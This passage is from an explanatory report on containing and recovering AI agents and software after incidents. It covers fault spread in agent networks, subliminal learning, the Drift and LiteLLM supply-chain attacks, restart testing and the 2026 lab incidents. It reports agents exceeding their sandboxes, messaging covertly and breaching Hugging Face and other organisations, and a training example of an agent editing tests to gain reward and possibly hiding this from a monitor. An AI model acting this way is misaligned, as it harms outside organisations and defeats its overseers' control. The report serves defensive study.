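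The team can also reduce the number of contacts. If it can't isolate agents in less than five hours, limiting each one to one contact an hour would lower R to 0.5, although handovers would be much slower.

R is an average, and individual incidents vary widely. With isolation after an hour, an affected agent makes six contacts, and there is a 53% chance (0.9<sup>6</sup>) that none of them passes on the fault. A company could therefore see no spread in its first incident and wrongly conclude that its isolation works.

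#### When the calculation fails

Real systems break all of the formula's assumptions. It assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts, that each contact is with a different healthy agent, and that each contact has an independent chance of passing on the fault. It also assumes that the fault starts in one place and that an isolated agent can't affect other agents.

**Repeated contacts** slow the spread. If an affected agent's 30 contacts over five hours are with the same five agents, six times each, it affects an average of 5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>), or about 2.3 agents, instead of 3. In the travel company, which has only 40 agents, many contacts in later generations would also be with agents that already had the fault.

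**Hubs** make a fault spread faster. Suppose 10% of agents are coordinators with 42 contacts an hour, and the other 90% have two. The average is still six, so with isolation after an hour, R still appears to be 0.6. But if agents receive contacts in the same proportions as they make them, 70% of newly affected agents will be coordinators. Each coordinator affects 4.2 others before the team isolates it, while an ordinary agent affects 0.2. The average across new cases is therefore 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 3, and the fault keeps spreading.

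This also means the team can greatly slow the spread by cutting off a few coordinators first. Ordinary agents would then have only 0.6 contacts an hour, and R would fall to 0.06. However, most joint tasks would stop, because coordinators assign the work.

R is less useful when many systems fail at once. If 1,000 machines install the same bad package within an hour, all of them are first cases, and even with an R of 0.6 the expected total would be 2,500. The team would also struggle to isolate 1,000 machines in an hour, and any delay would raise R.

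Finally, an isolated agent can still affect others through what it left behind, such as the false rule in the travel company's shared notes.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Early experiments showed how quickly a fault could spread. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated groups of up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images. The agents talked in random pairs, and a malicious image passed from one agent's memory to another's, reaching almost the whole group in about 30 rounds.

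Gu and colleagues also worked out when such a spread would die out. In each pair, only the agent asking the questions could pass on the image, and each agent had that role about half the time. The spread therefore stops if an agent's chance of recovering in each round is at least half the chance that an affected questioner passes on the image. This threshold corresponds to an R of 1. However, the agents were paired at random, so the network had no hubs, unlike most workplaces.

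The way a group of agents is organized also affects how much faulty members reduce its performance. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues) compared small groups in which some agents made mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% in groups with a supervisor above agents who also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements. A supervisor can catch a worker's mistakes, but it is also connected to every worker, so the same arrangement could do badly if the supervisor were the faulty agent.

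Later researchers tried cutting links during an attack. *G-Safeguard* (2025) describes a system that maps who said what to whom, uses a trained detector to predict which agents an attack has affected, and cuts the links that carry their messages. Its developers report that it recovered more than 40% of performance under prompt injection and also worked in larger groups. The system leaves the agents running, so one that has lost its links could still do harm through its own tools.

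Defenses can also reduce useful cooperation between agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) tested giving agents general safety instructions and giving them false memories of having handled malicious messages safely. Both reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together. An agent that distrusts other agents' messages may also reject legitimate requests.

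Isolation can also cut off healthy agents when the detector is wrong. Suppose a company has 200 agents, four of which are faulty, and its detector flags 95% of faulty agents and 5% of healthy ones. The company would isolate about 14 agents, ten of them healthy. Waiting for more evidence would spare some of those ten but give the four faulty agents more time to affect others. As with other automatic restrictions, the false alarms are usually acceptable if isolation is easy to reverse, except perhaps for a coordinator, whose removal stops everything that depends on it.

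Chen and colleagues criticise the common practice of measuring success by rates of successful attacks and immediate blocking, because these rates can't distinguish stopping an event from repairing its cause. For example, an experiment that ends as soon as the messages stop wouldn't detect a false rule that agents had already saved.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that if the teacher is faulty, removing the bad examples from its text doesn't always protect the student.

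In one experiment, the researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only sequences in the correct format, so the data contained no words. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers and asked for its favourite animal. The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

A harmful trait spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They first removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, including some that endorsed violence. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and students trained on a normal teacher's numbers gave them less than 1% of the time.

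The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to one model rather than information that would affect any model. Showing the numbers to a model in its prompt, without training it on them, didn't pass on the trait either. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's output moves a student towards that teacher if both started from the same weights.

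The experiments were artificial, since few developers fine-tune a chatbot only on number sequences. The researchers also could not predict which traits would pass on. The results therefore don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But they give developers a reason to quarantine all the training data a faulty model generated, including text that looks clean, especially if the student shares the faulty model's base model. Developers who still need the data can have an unrelated model generate a replacement.

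### Salesloft Drift

Drift, a chat tool from Salesloft, talks to visitors on a business's website. Many businesses connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, so Drift held access tokens for all of those businesses. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to read those records.

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), the thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August. Google's researchers estimated that the thefts potentially affected more than 700 organisations. The attacker did not have to break into each organisation separately, because Salesforce accepted the tokens as valid.

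The same arrangement made containment quick once it started. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token for the Drift connection, including refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. Customers didn't have to find their own tokens or know about the theft, but those who relied on Drift lost the connection, whether or not the attacker had accessed their data.

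But the revocation covered only the Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google warned that the theft had also affected other Drift connections and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. The attacker had used some of these tokens on 9 August to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and also disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. In early September, Salesloft took Drift offline.

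Salesloft also could not revoke the passwords and keys that customers had written in their records. The internet company Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them, but replaced them all. Every affected organisation had to do a similar search, because only it knew which systems would accept those credentials.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one connection. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole credentials. Unlike Salesloft, LiteLLM's developers could not revoke the stolen credentials centrally, because they belonged to thousands of users and worked on many systems.

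#### An earlier containment that failed

The fault came from Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. Attackers first compromised Trivy in late February, and its developers replaced their credentials after the incident became public on 1 March. Mondoo, a security company, says the developers did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The replacement took several days, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to steal the new ones. Aqua Security (2026) described one stage of the attack as "incomplete early containment".

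To avoid this, a team can revoke every old credential before issuing any new ones. Services that depend on the old ones will stop for a while, which is probably why teams prefer to replace credentials gradually.

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes the package, automatically installed it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three mistakes that let the fault pass from the scanner to the package. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived publishing credentials, and nobody had pinned the scanner to a known version. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* describes such credentials as the clearest route beyond Trivy, because they let the attackers release software under a name that users already trusted.

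LiteLLM's founders planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could still read the code but would not have access to the credentials needed to publish it.

#### How long the bad versions were available

The first bad version appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Accounts differ on how long it stayed available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

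The download counts differ too. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis, which found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over a longer period. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it ran the quarantine, and the longer period is consistent with its larger count. As with downloaded models, neither count shows how many companies used the package.

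Users checking for exposure should use the longest plausible period. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check. The period ends at 16:00 because LiteLLM's developers and PyPI had deleted the bad versions by then.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the compromised package reached an engineer's machine as a dependency of a plugin in his coding tool. A bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led the engineer to investigate. Without that bug, the code might have run unnoticed for longer.

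#### Which users escaped

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Users who had pinned an older version didn't get the bad code. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, also avoided it because the developers had pinned the packages inside the image.

Pinning LiteLLM directly wasn't always enough, because many users got it through another package. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the bad versions. A company therefore has to pin its indirect dependencies too, usually with a lock file that records the exact version and hash of every package.

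PyPI also recommends a waiting period, in which a company's software doesn't install any package version less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked both bad versions, because they were gone within hours. But it can delay urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to let those through. Waiting works best if somebody else inspects new releases in the meantime. If every user waited, a fault that appears only in use would take longer to find.

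#### The clean-up downstream

Deleting the package from PyPI stopped new downloads but not the harm on machines that already had it. FutureSearch advised users to delete saved copies, because an installer could otherwise reinstall the bad version without contacting PyPI. The malicious code also tried to install a separate program that would remain after LiteLLM was removed. Above all, users had to replace every credential on each affected machine. CloudSEK's researchers told ITPro (*The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, 2026) that removing LiteLLM doesn't invalidate a key that somebody has already copied.

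LiteLLM's developers paused all releases, replaced their own credentials and checked earlier versions against the published source code. They released a clean version on 30 March, six days after the attack. Their customers' clean-up was much slower. The recruitment company Mercor, whose clients include Anthropic and OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and had hired outside investigators.

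In August, the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen credentials and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). One large technology company told the researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced all of its exposed credentials. Beaumont tested them, as the company's rules allowed, and found that almost all still worked about five months after the theft. Hudson Rock couldn't warn everyone affected because some files contained passwords but nothing to identify their owner.

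Most of these exposures began before the LiteLLM compromise, although news reports often attribute all of them to it. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were in the stolen data before the bad LiteLLM versions appeared, which suggests Trivy was the source. If the total is about 2,500, only about 125 organisations first appeared afterwards. CloudSEK stresses that its similar count measures exposure, not confirmed break-ins.

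#### The key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM published another malicious version on 21 October 2026. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a configuration file that the company accidentally made public on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the file became public, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token that gave control of all the company's code.

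After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted short-lived publishing credentials, which are of little use to a thief who tries them later. They didn't help in October because the attacker controlled the release process. The company had also relaxed its approval rules that week to publish fixes faster, though Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the stricter rules anyway.

The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. LiteLLM's container images stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to the image store. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the images labelled "latest" and "main-stable" also contained the malicious code. Like a model alias, "main-stable" is a label that can be moved to a different version, so users who chose it may have wrongly thought they had pinned a safe one.

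Users downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run at the owners' expense. This was less than three hours after PyPI froze the package, so a company that waited until the next morning to replace its credentials could already have been too late.

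LiteLLM was more thorough this time. As soon as its staff suspected that the attacker had compromised their accounts on GitHub, where they keep their code, they removed every member from the GitHub organisation except one whose account they were confident was safe. They also began revoking all credentials for internal systems and suppliers, whether or not they had evidence that the attacker had seen them. This interrupted everyone's work, but it left the attacker no working token to collect the replacement credentials.

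## Checking containment before restarting

If anyone on LiteLLM's staff had tried their leaked master key, they would have found that it still worked. Before a team restarts a faulty system, someone has to test each repair, because a ticket marked "done" may be wrong.

### The checks in key practice 7

The seventh of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA covers what to check before agents resume work. The table applies the National Law Review's summary of these checks to the invoice agent.

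| Check | What the invoice company could do |
|---|---|
| Rebuild from verified versions of the weights, harness, container images and tool settings | Reinstall the harness from a copy saved before the fault could have begun, and compare hashes; select the model by its exact version |
| Patch or report any weakness the agent exploited | Have the bank reject payments to accounts that aren't on the approved list |
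| Confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown all work | Attempt a one-cent payment to an unlisted test account; try the old bank token |
| Confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident | Replay the eleven payments against the bank's test system |
| Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk | Name the person who accepted the risk, and set a date to review it |

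The one-cent payment tests three controls at once. The bank should refuse it, the log should record the attempt, and an alert should reach the person on duty. Without a deliberate violation, a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing.

The company also has to test that it can stop the agent again. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to every system and stopped all activity. The drill should cover agents that work as a team, so the invoice company would have to include both sub-agents. It would also have to wait until after 2 a.m., when the hidden nightly job used to start a new copy.

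According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want people and AI systems to try to defeat the controls before operators rely on them. Operators should use AI for these tests only where its out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they are satisfied with the risk.

A useful record of the remaining risk is specific, because a later investigator would learn almost nothing from "Residual risk: low". The company could write that the agent made no wrong payment in 1,500 test runs, that a failure rate of up to 0.2% is still possible, that a daily limit caps the loss at $5,000, and that the head of finance accepted this risk until 30 June.

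### Training-safe recovery

When an incident happens during training, the repair can affect what the model learns. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which must not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by rewarding it when its programs pass a set of tests. The agent starts editing the tests so that broken programs pass. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning raises an alarm, and engineers pause the run.

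If the engineers lock the test files and resume from the latest checkpoint, the weights will still contain whatever the model learned from the rewards for cheating. If they resume without locking the files, the model will keep earning those rewards.

The engineers could also penalise the agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The agent might then stop editing tests, or it might only stop mentioning the edits in its reasoning. There would be fewer alarms either way, so the engineers could no longer use the monitor to tell whether the repair had worked.

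A safer repair is to lock the test files, discard the affected runs, return to a checkpoint from before the first edit, and keep the monitor's alarms out of the reward. The engineers can also compare the files before and after each run, which reveals an edit regardless of what the agent writes about it. Keeping the alarms out of the reward gives up an easily obtained training signal, but it keeps the monitor useful as a check.

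### Why a restored agent may not match the world

Rebuilding from a verified version can create a new fault if the agent was partway through a job. Suppose the invoice agent saves its state at 10:00 and pays a supplier at 10:05. At 10:06 the company withdraws its approval of a second supplier, and at 10:07 the agent crashes. An engineer restores the 10:00 checkpoint. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it may pay the first supplier again. It also still treats the second supplier as approved.

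In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in five systems that save and restore agents. They ran 347 tasks on each system, for 1,735 runs in all. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent remembers approving a settings file, but the file has reverted to a version it never checked | 67.2% |
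| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a successful test, but the code dates from before the repair that the test covered | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
| The agent acts differently the second time | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the original selection found | 67.7% |
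| The agent has forgotten an action that took effect | It requests a second access key, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it | 2.3% |

The failures depended on what each system saved. LangGraph and CrewAI save an agent's progress through its work but not the files it changes. LangGraph's checkpoints omitted something relevant in 86% of runs, and CrewAI's did in 95%. Hermes and Cline save files, but their checkpoints combined parts from different moments in about 70% of runs, partly because Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately. E2B saves the agent's whole isolated environment, including memory and running programs, and had neither problem. But no checkpoint can restore the outside world, and in 16% of E2B runs something outside had changed in a way that mattered.

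Wu and colleagues used a broad test for these percentages, counting a difference as relevant if it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, even if it did neither. AI agents identified the failures, but a manual check found that 98.7% of those reported were real. The 2.3% figure is probably too low for agents that pay bills or send messages, because most of the tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments.

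#### Payments and other lasting actions

Changing when the agent saves its state doesn't solve the problem of forgotten actions. If an agent crashes after paying but before recording the payment, it may pay twice, like the refund agent. If it records the payment first and then crashes, it may never pay. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows involving payments, messages or changes to resources, and interrupted each between the action and the recording of it. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 of the 96, and recording first did so in 93.

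The system that receives the request can prevent duplicates. If the agent attaches the same unique reference to every attempt at one payment, the bank can recognise a repeat and refuse it. Where the receiving system doesn't offer this, the team should compare the agent's records with the outside world before restarting it:

1. Get a list from the bank of every payment it has accepted since the checkpoint, and mark those invoices as paid.
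2. Replace the agent's saved permissions, approvals and supplier list with current ones.
3. Cancel any approval that the agent has already used, so that it can't authorise a second payment.
4. Repeat every check whose subject may have changed, such as a scan of files that the restoration has replaced.

Vague words in an agent's saved notes can also change meaning after a restoration. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references that depended on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". A note that says "prices are correct now" becomes misleading if the agent reads it again three days later. Including the date and the version of the price list in the note avoids this problem.

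### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the team tests the repaired agent 300 times and the fault never appears. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 1%. At 10,000 runs a day, a 1% rate would mean about 100 failures daily.

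For any large number of clean runs, dividing 3 by that number gives roughly the same bound.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Daily failures still possible at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The team should compare the bound with how often the fault appeared before the repair. If the fault originally appeared about once in 500 runs, there is a 55% chance of seeing 300 clean runs even if the repair did nothing. The team would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault if it were still there.

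This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the team runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent behaves almost identically each time a scenario is repeated, the team has closer to 30 trials than 300, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

The team must also count every test, including failed ones. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a set of 300 runs has a 22% chance of having no failures. If engineers make a trivial change after each failed set and try again, they have a 72% chance of getting at least one set without failures in five attempts. Wu and colleagues describe a similar danger in agents that return to a checkpoint and repeat a random decision until it comes out favourably.

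The number of failures a company can tolerate depends on the harm they do. Giving a hundred customers the wrong opening hours is a nuisance, but sending a hundred payments to a fraudster could ruin a small company. When even one failure would be too many, testing the model can't give enough assurance, so the company needs a limit that doesn't rely on the model's behaviour, such as the bank's rule against unlisted accounts. That rule works the same way every time, so the company can test it with a few attempts of each kind.

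### What a replay can show

Engineers can replay an incident by sending the agent's recorded actions to the new controls. In the invoice case, they would submit the eleven payments to the bank's test system and confirm that it refuses all of them. They can also rerun the agent on the original emails and see what it does. A single clean rerun may be luck, so the calculation above applies.

Even 300 clean reruns of the same incident would test the containment only against that incident. The bank's new rule stops payments to unlisted accounts, so it would block the payment in every rerun. But it would not stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier ten times the amount due, or from paying the wrong account after someone changed a supplier's details on the approved list.

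Engineers can test the repair against variants of the incident by changing one feature at a time, such as the source of the bad information, the amount, the recipient or the tool. It helps if someone other than the repair's author writes some of these tests and keeps them secret until the end. Otherwise the author may unintentionally produce a repair that handles only the known test cases.

An agent that rewrites its own memory needs a longer test, because an old note can still become a new rule after the restart. Chen and colleagues recommend testing whether a bad influence returns once the agent starts adapting again, but found few studies of this kind. Until more are available, a team can switch the agent's memory back on in the test environment and run the agent through several weeks' worth of work before returning it to customers.

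### Returning in stages

Tests can't reproduce everything an agent will meet in use, so it is safer to return it to work gradually. Suppose a larger company has 10,000 invoices a day. It could restart its invoice agents as follows:

| Stage | What the agents do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Process saved invoices, including those from the incident and its variants, in an isolated environment | The controls let any wrong payment through |
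| Operation without real effects | Read today's invoices and propose payments, while staff make the real ones | An agent proposes a payment to an unlisted account |
| Small share of traffic | Pay 5% of invoices, with a low daily limit | The bank's records and the agents' records disagree on any payment |
| Wider use | Pay 25%, then 50%, then all | Any earlier condition occurs, or errors exceed the rate that the company has accepted |

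The company should write down the conditions for stopping the agents before it starts, and have software enforce them where it can, because after a week of good results people may be tempted to explain away a single bad payment. If one of the conditions occurs, the agents should stop, and the count of clean runs should start again from zero after the next repair.

Each stage should last for a set number of runs rather than a set number of days. At 5% of traffic, the agents would handle 500 invoices a day and reach 1,500 in three days. At 1%, they would need 15 days.

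Tests without real effects can miss faults. If the harness only simulates payments, the agents never see the bank reject one, and how they respond to a rejection may be part of the fault. Running them on a small share of live traffic tests this, provided the sample is representative. A company that starts with only its simplest invoices will learn little about how the agents handle difficult ones, although it makes sense to leave the largest payments until last.

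OpenAI resumed work in a similar way after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Some of the driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo gradually installed a fix in 2025, but there were still reports that the problem had continued.

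*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives Waymo's own account. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software wrongly classified some cars as blocking the bus and moved them out of its way. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and after "successful validation", which the filing doesn't describe, the company repaired all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

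On 20 November the Austin Independent School District in Texas (Austin ISD) complained that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because installation didn't finish until 17 November. But the reports continued, and by 1 December Austin ISD had recorded its 20th violation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo filed its formal recall on 10 December, but this didn't change the cars' software, because every car already had the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the total at 24 by mid-January.

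At least one later violation had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Replaying the September incident would not have revealed this weakness, because the mistake was made by a person rather than by the software's prediction. It might have been revealed by testing whether the whole service, including its remote staff, kept cars behind stopped buses.

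Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that was true, it doesn't show that the repair worked. To show that, Waymo would need to compare how often its cars passed stopped buses before and after the update, as a share of all the stopped buses they met.

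In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a lack of citations can't put an upper bound on the failure rate unless Waymo also reports how many stopped buses its cars met and how reliably violations were noticed.

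Waymo had ways to contain the fault while it gathered that evidence. The behaviour had appeared only with the August release, so the company could have considered restoring the previous one, though it would have lost any improvements made since. It could also have kept its cars off the roads around Austin's schools while buses were picking up and dropping off children. The district asked for this and says Waymo refused. A restriction limited to those hours would have cost the company some fares, and it could have lifted the restriction a few routes at a time as it confirmed that its cars stayed behind stopped buses.

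## How containment went in the laboratory incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had to contain their own agents, which had gone beyond their intended limits during training and testing and reached other organisations' computers, websites or data. A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 cases that the four companies disclosed between July and October, but by his own tally the true number is probably over 80.

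The table lists nine cases. It separates the time to contain from the time to discover, which runs from the start of the activity until the developer noticed it.

| Incident | Began | Time to discover | Time to contain | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: one cyber evaluation | January | About seven months (August) | Unknown | Date unknown |
| Anthropic: three more cyber evaluations | April (earliest) | About three months (23–24 July) | Evaluations stopped the same day; clean-up at the victims took longer | 27 July |
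| OpenAI: DseWiki website | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | Public in September |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown (Google confirmed it in September) | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | 10 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 days (19 July) | Unknown; OpenAI began stopping runs the same day | 20 or 21 July |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 72 days (28 September) | Unknown; Anthropic ended the process after finding the tip | 7 October |
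| OpenAI: training run | 20 September | Unknown | About 2.5 hours after the alert | Public in late September |
| Meta: one outside company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public on 5 August |

Most of these dates come from the companies themselves, and some cases rest on very little reporting. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) is the source for the case of DseWiki, a German website for programmers that OpenAI's agents took over and used as a forum. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's model breached another company's systems during a security test. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the US congressman's website, adds that Meta was working with an independent testing company. When a developer works with an outside tester, both need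 to know who can stop the test.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the agents' messages but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

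On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

OpenAI repaired the server, but the fault was in the agents, which went back to work on the repaired machine. The leaders of the July response didn't realise that the agents were communicating, although another team had seen this in May. Had they known, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations off until somebody understood the agents' behaviour.

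Pausing would also have caused little disruption, because no customers were waiting for the results and OpenAI could have resumed the evaluation later. It has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI also tested its current monitor on records of the incident and concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was an easier test than an unfamiliar fault would be, because the company had used the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the evaluation after the alert on 27 June.

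The response that finally stopped the agents began on 19 July, after an alert about unusual credential use. OpenAI started shutting down the evaluation runs that day and connected them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. It notified Hugging Face and publicly announced its involvement on 21 July. It also quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible. Its timeline doesn't show when the last run ended, so the time to contain the incident is unknown.

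By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 19 July, a different model in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the material would have remained.

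The agents had also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. OpenAI kept looking for other affected organisations after the attack. By late October it had informed more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure covers OpenAI's wider review, not only the July attack.

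### How Hugging Face contained the attack

Hugging Face contained its side of the attack before OpenAI had noticed anything wrong. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its staff took these steps:

- closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in;
- rebuilt the affected machines;
- revoked and replaced the credentials that the agents had reached, and began replacing others as a precaution;
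- checked its published software, and found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets;
- reported the attack to the police, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record. Hugging Face couldn't switch off agents running on another company's computers, but it could make its own systems reject them. The agents kept running at OpenAI for at least three more days.

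The intrusion spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that weekend cover was weak, though the company hasn't published the exact time of its first alert.

Hugging Face then used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agents had done. This included reconstructing the timeline, listing the credentials involved and separating real damage from decoys. It took hours instead of the days it would usually take.

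Hugging Face first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Otherwise, a team may lose its first hours to blocked requests while the credentials it needs to find are still valid.

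### An automatic stop that failed

OpenAI noticed its September incident much sooner. On 20 September a model in a training run reached an outside chatbot, although the run was supposed to have no internet access. The company's monitor raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", OpenAI said, as quoted by NDTV. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

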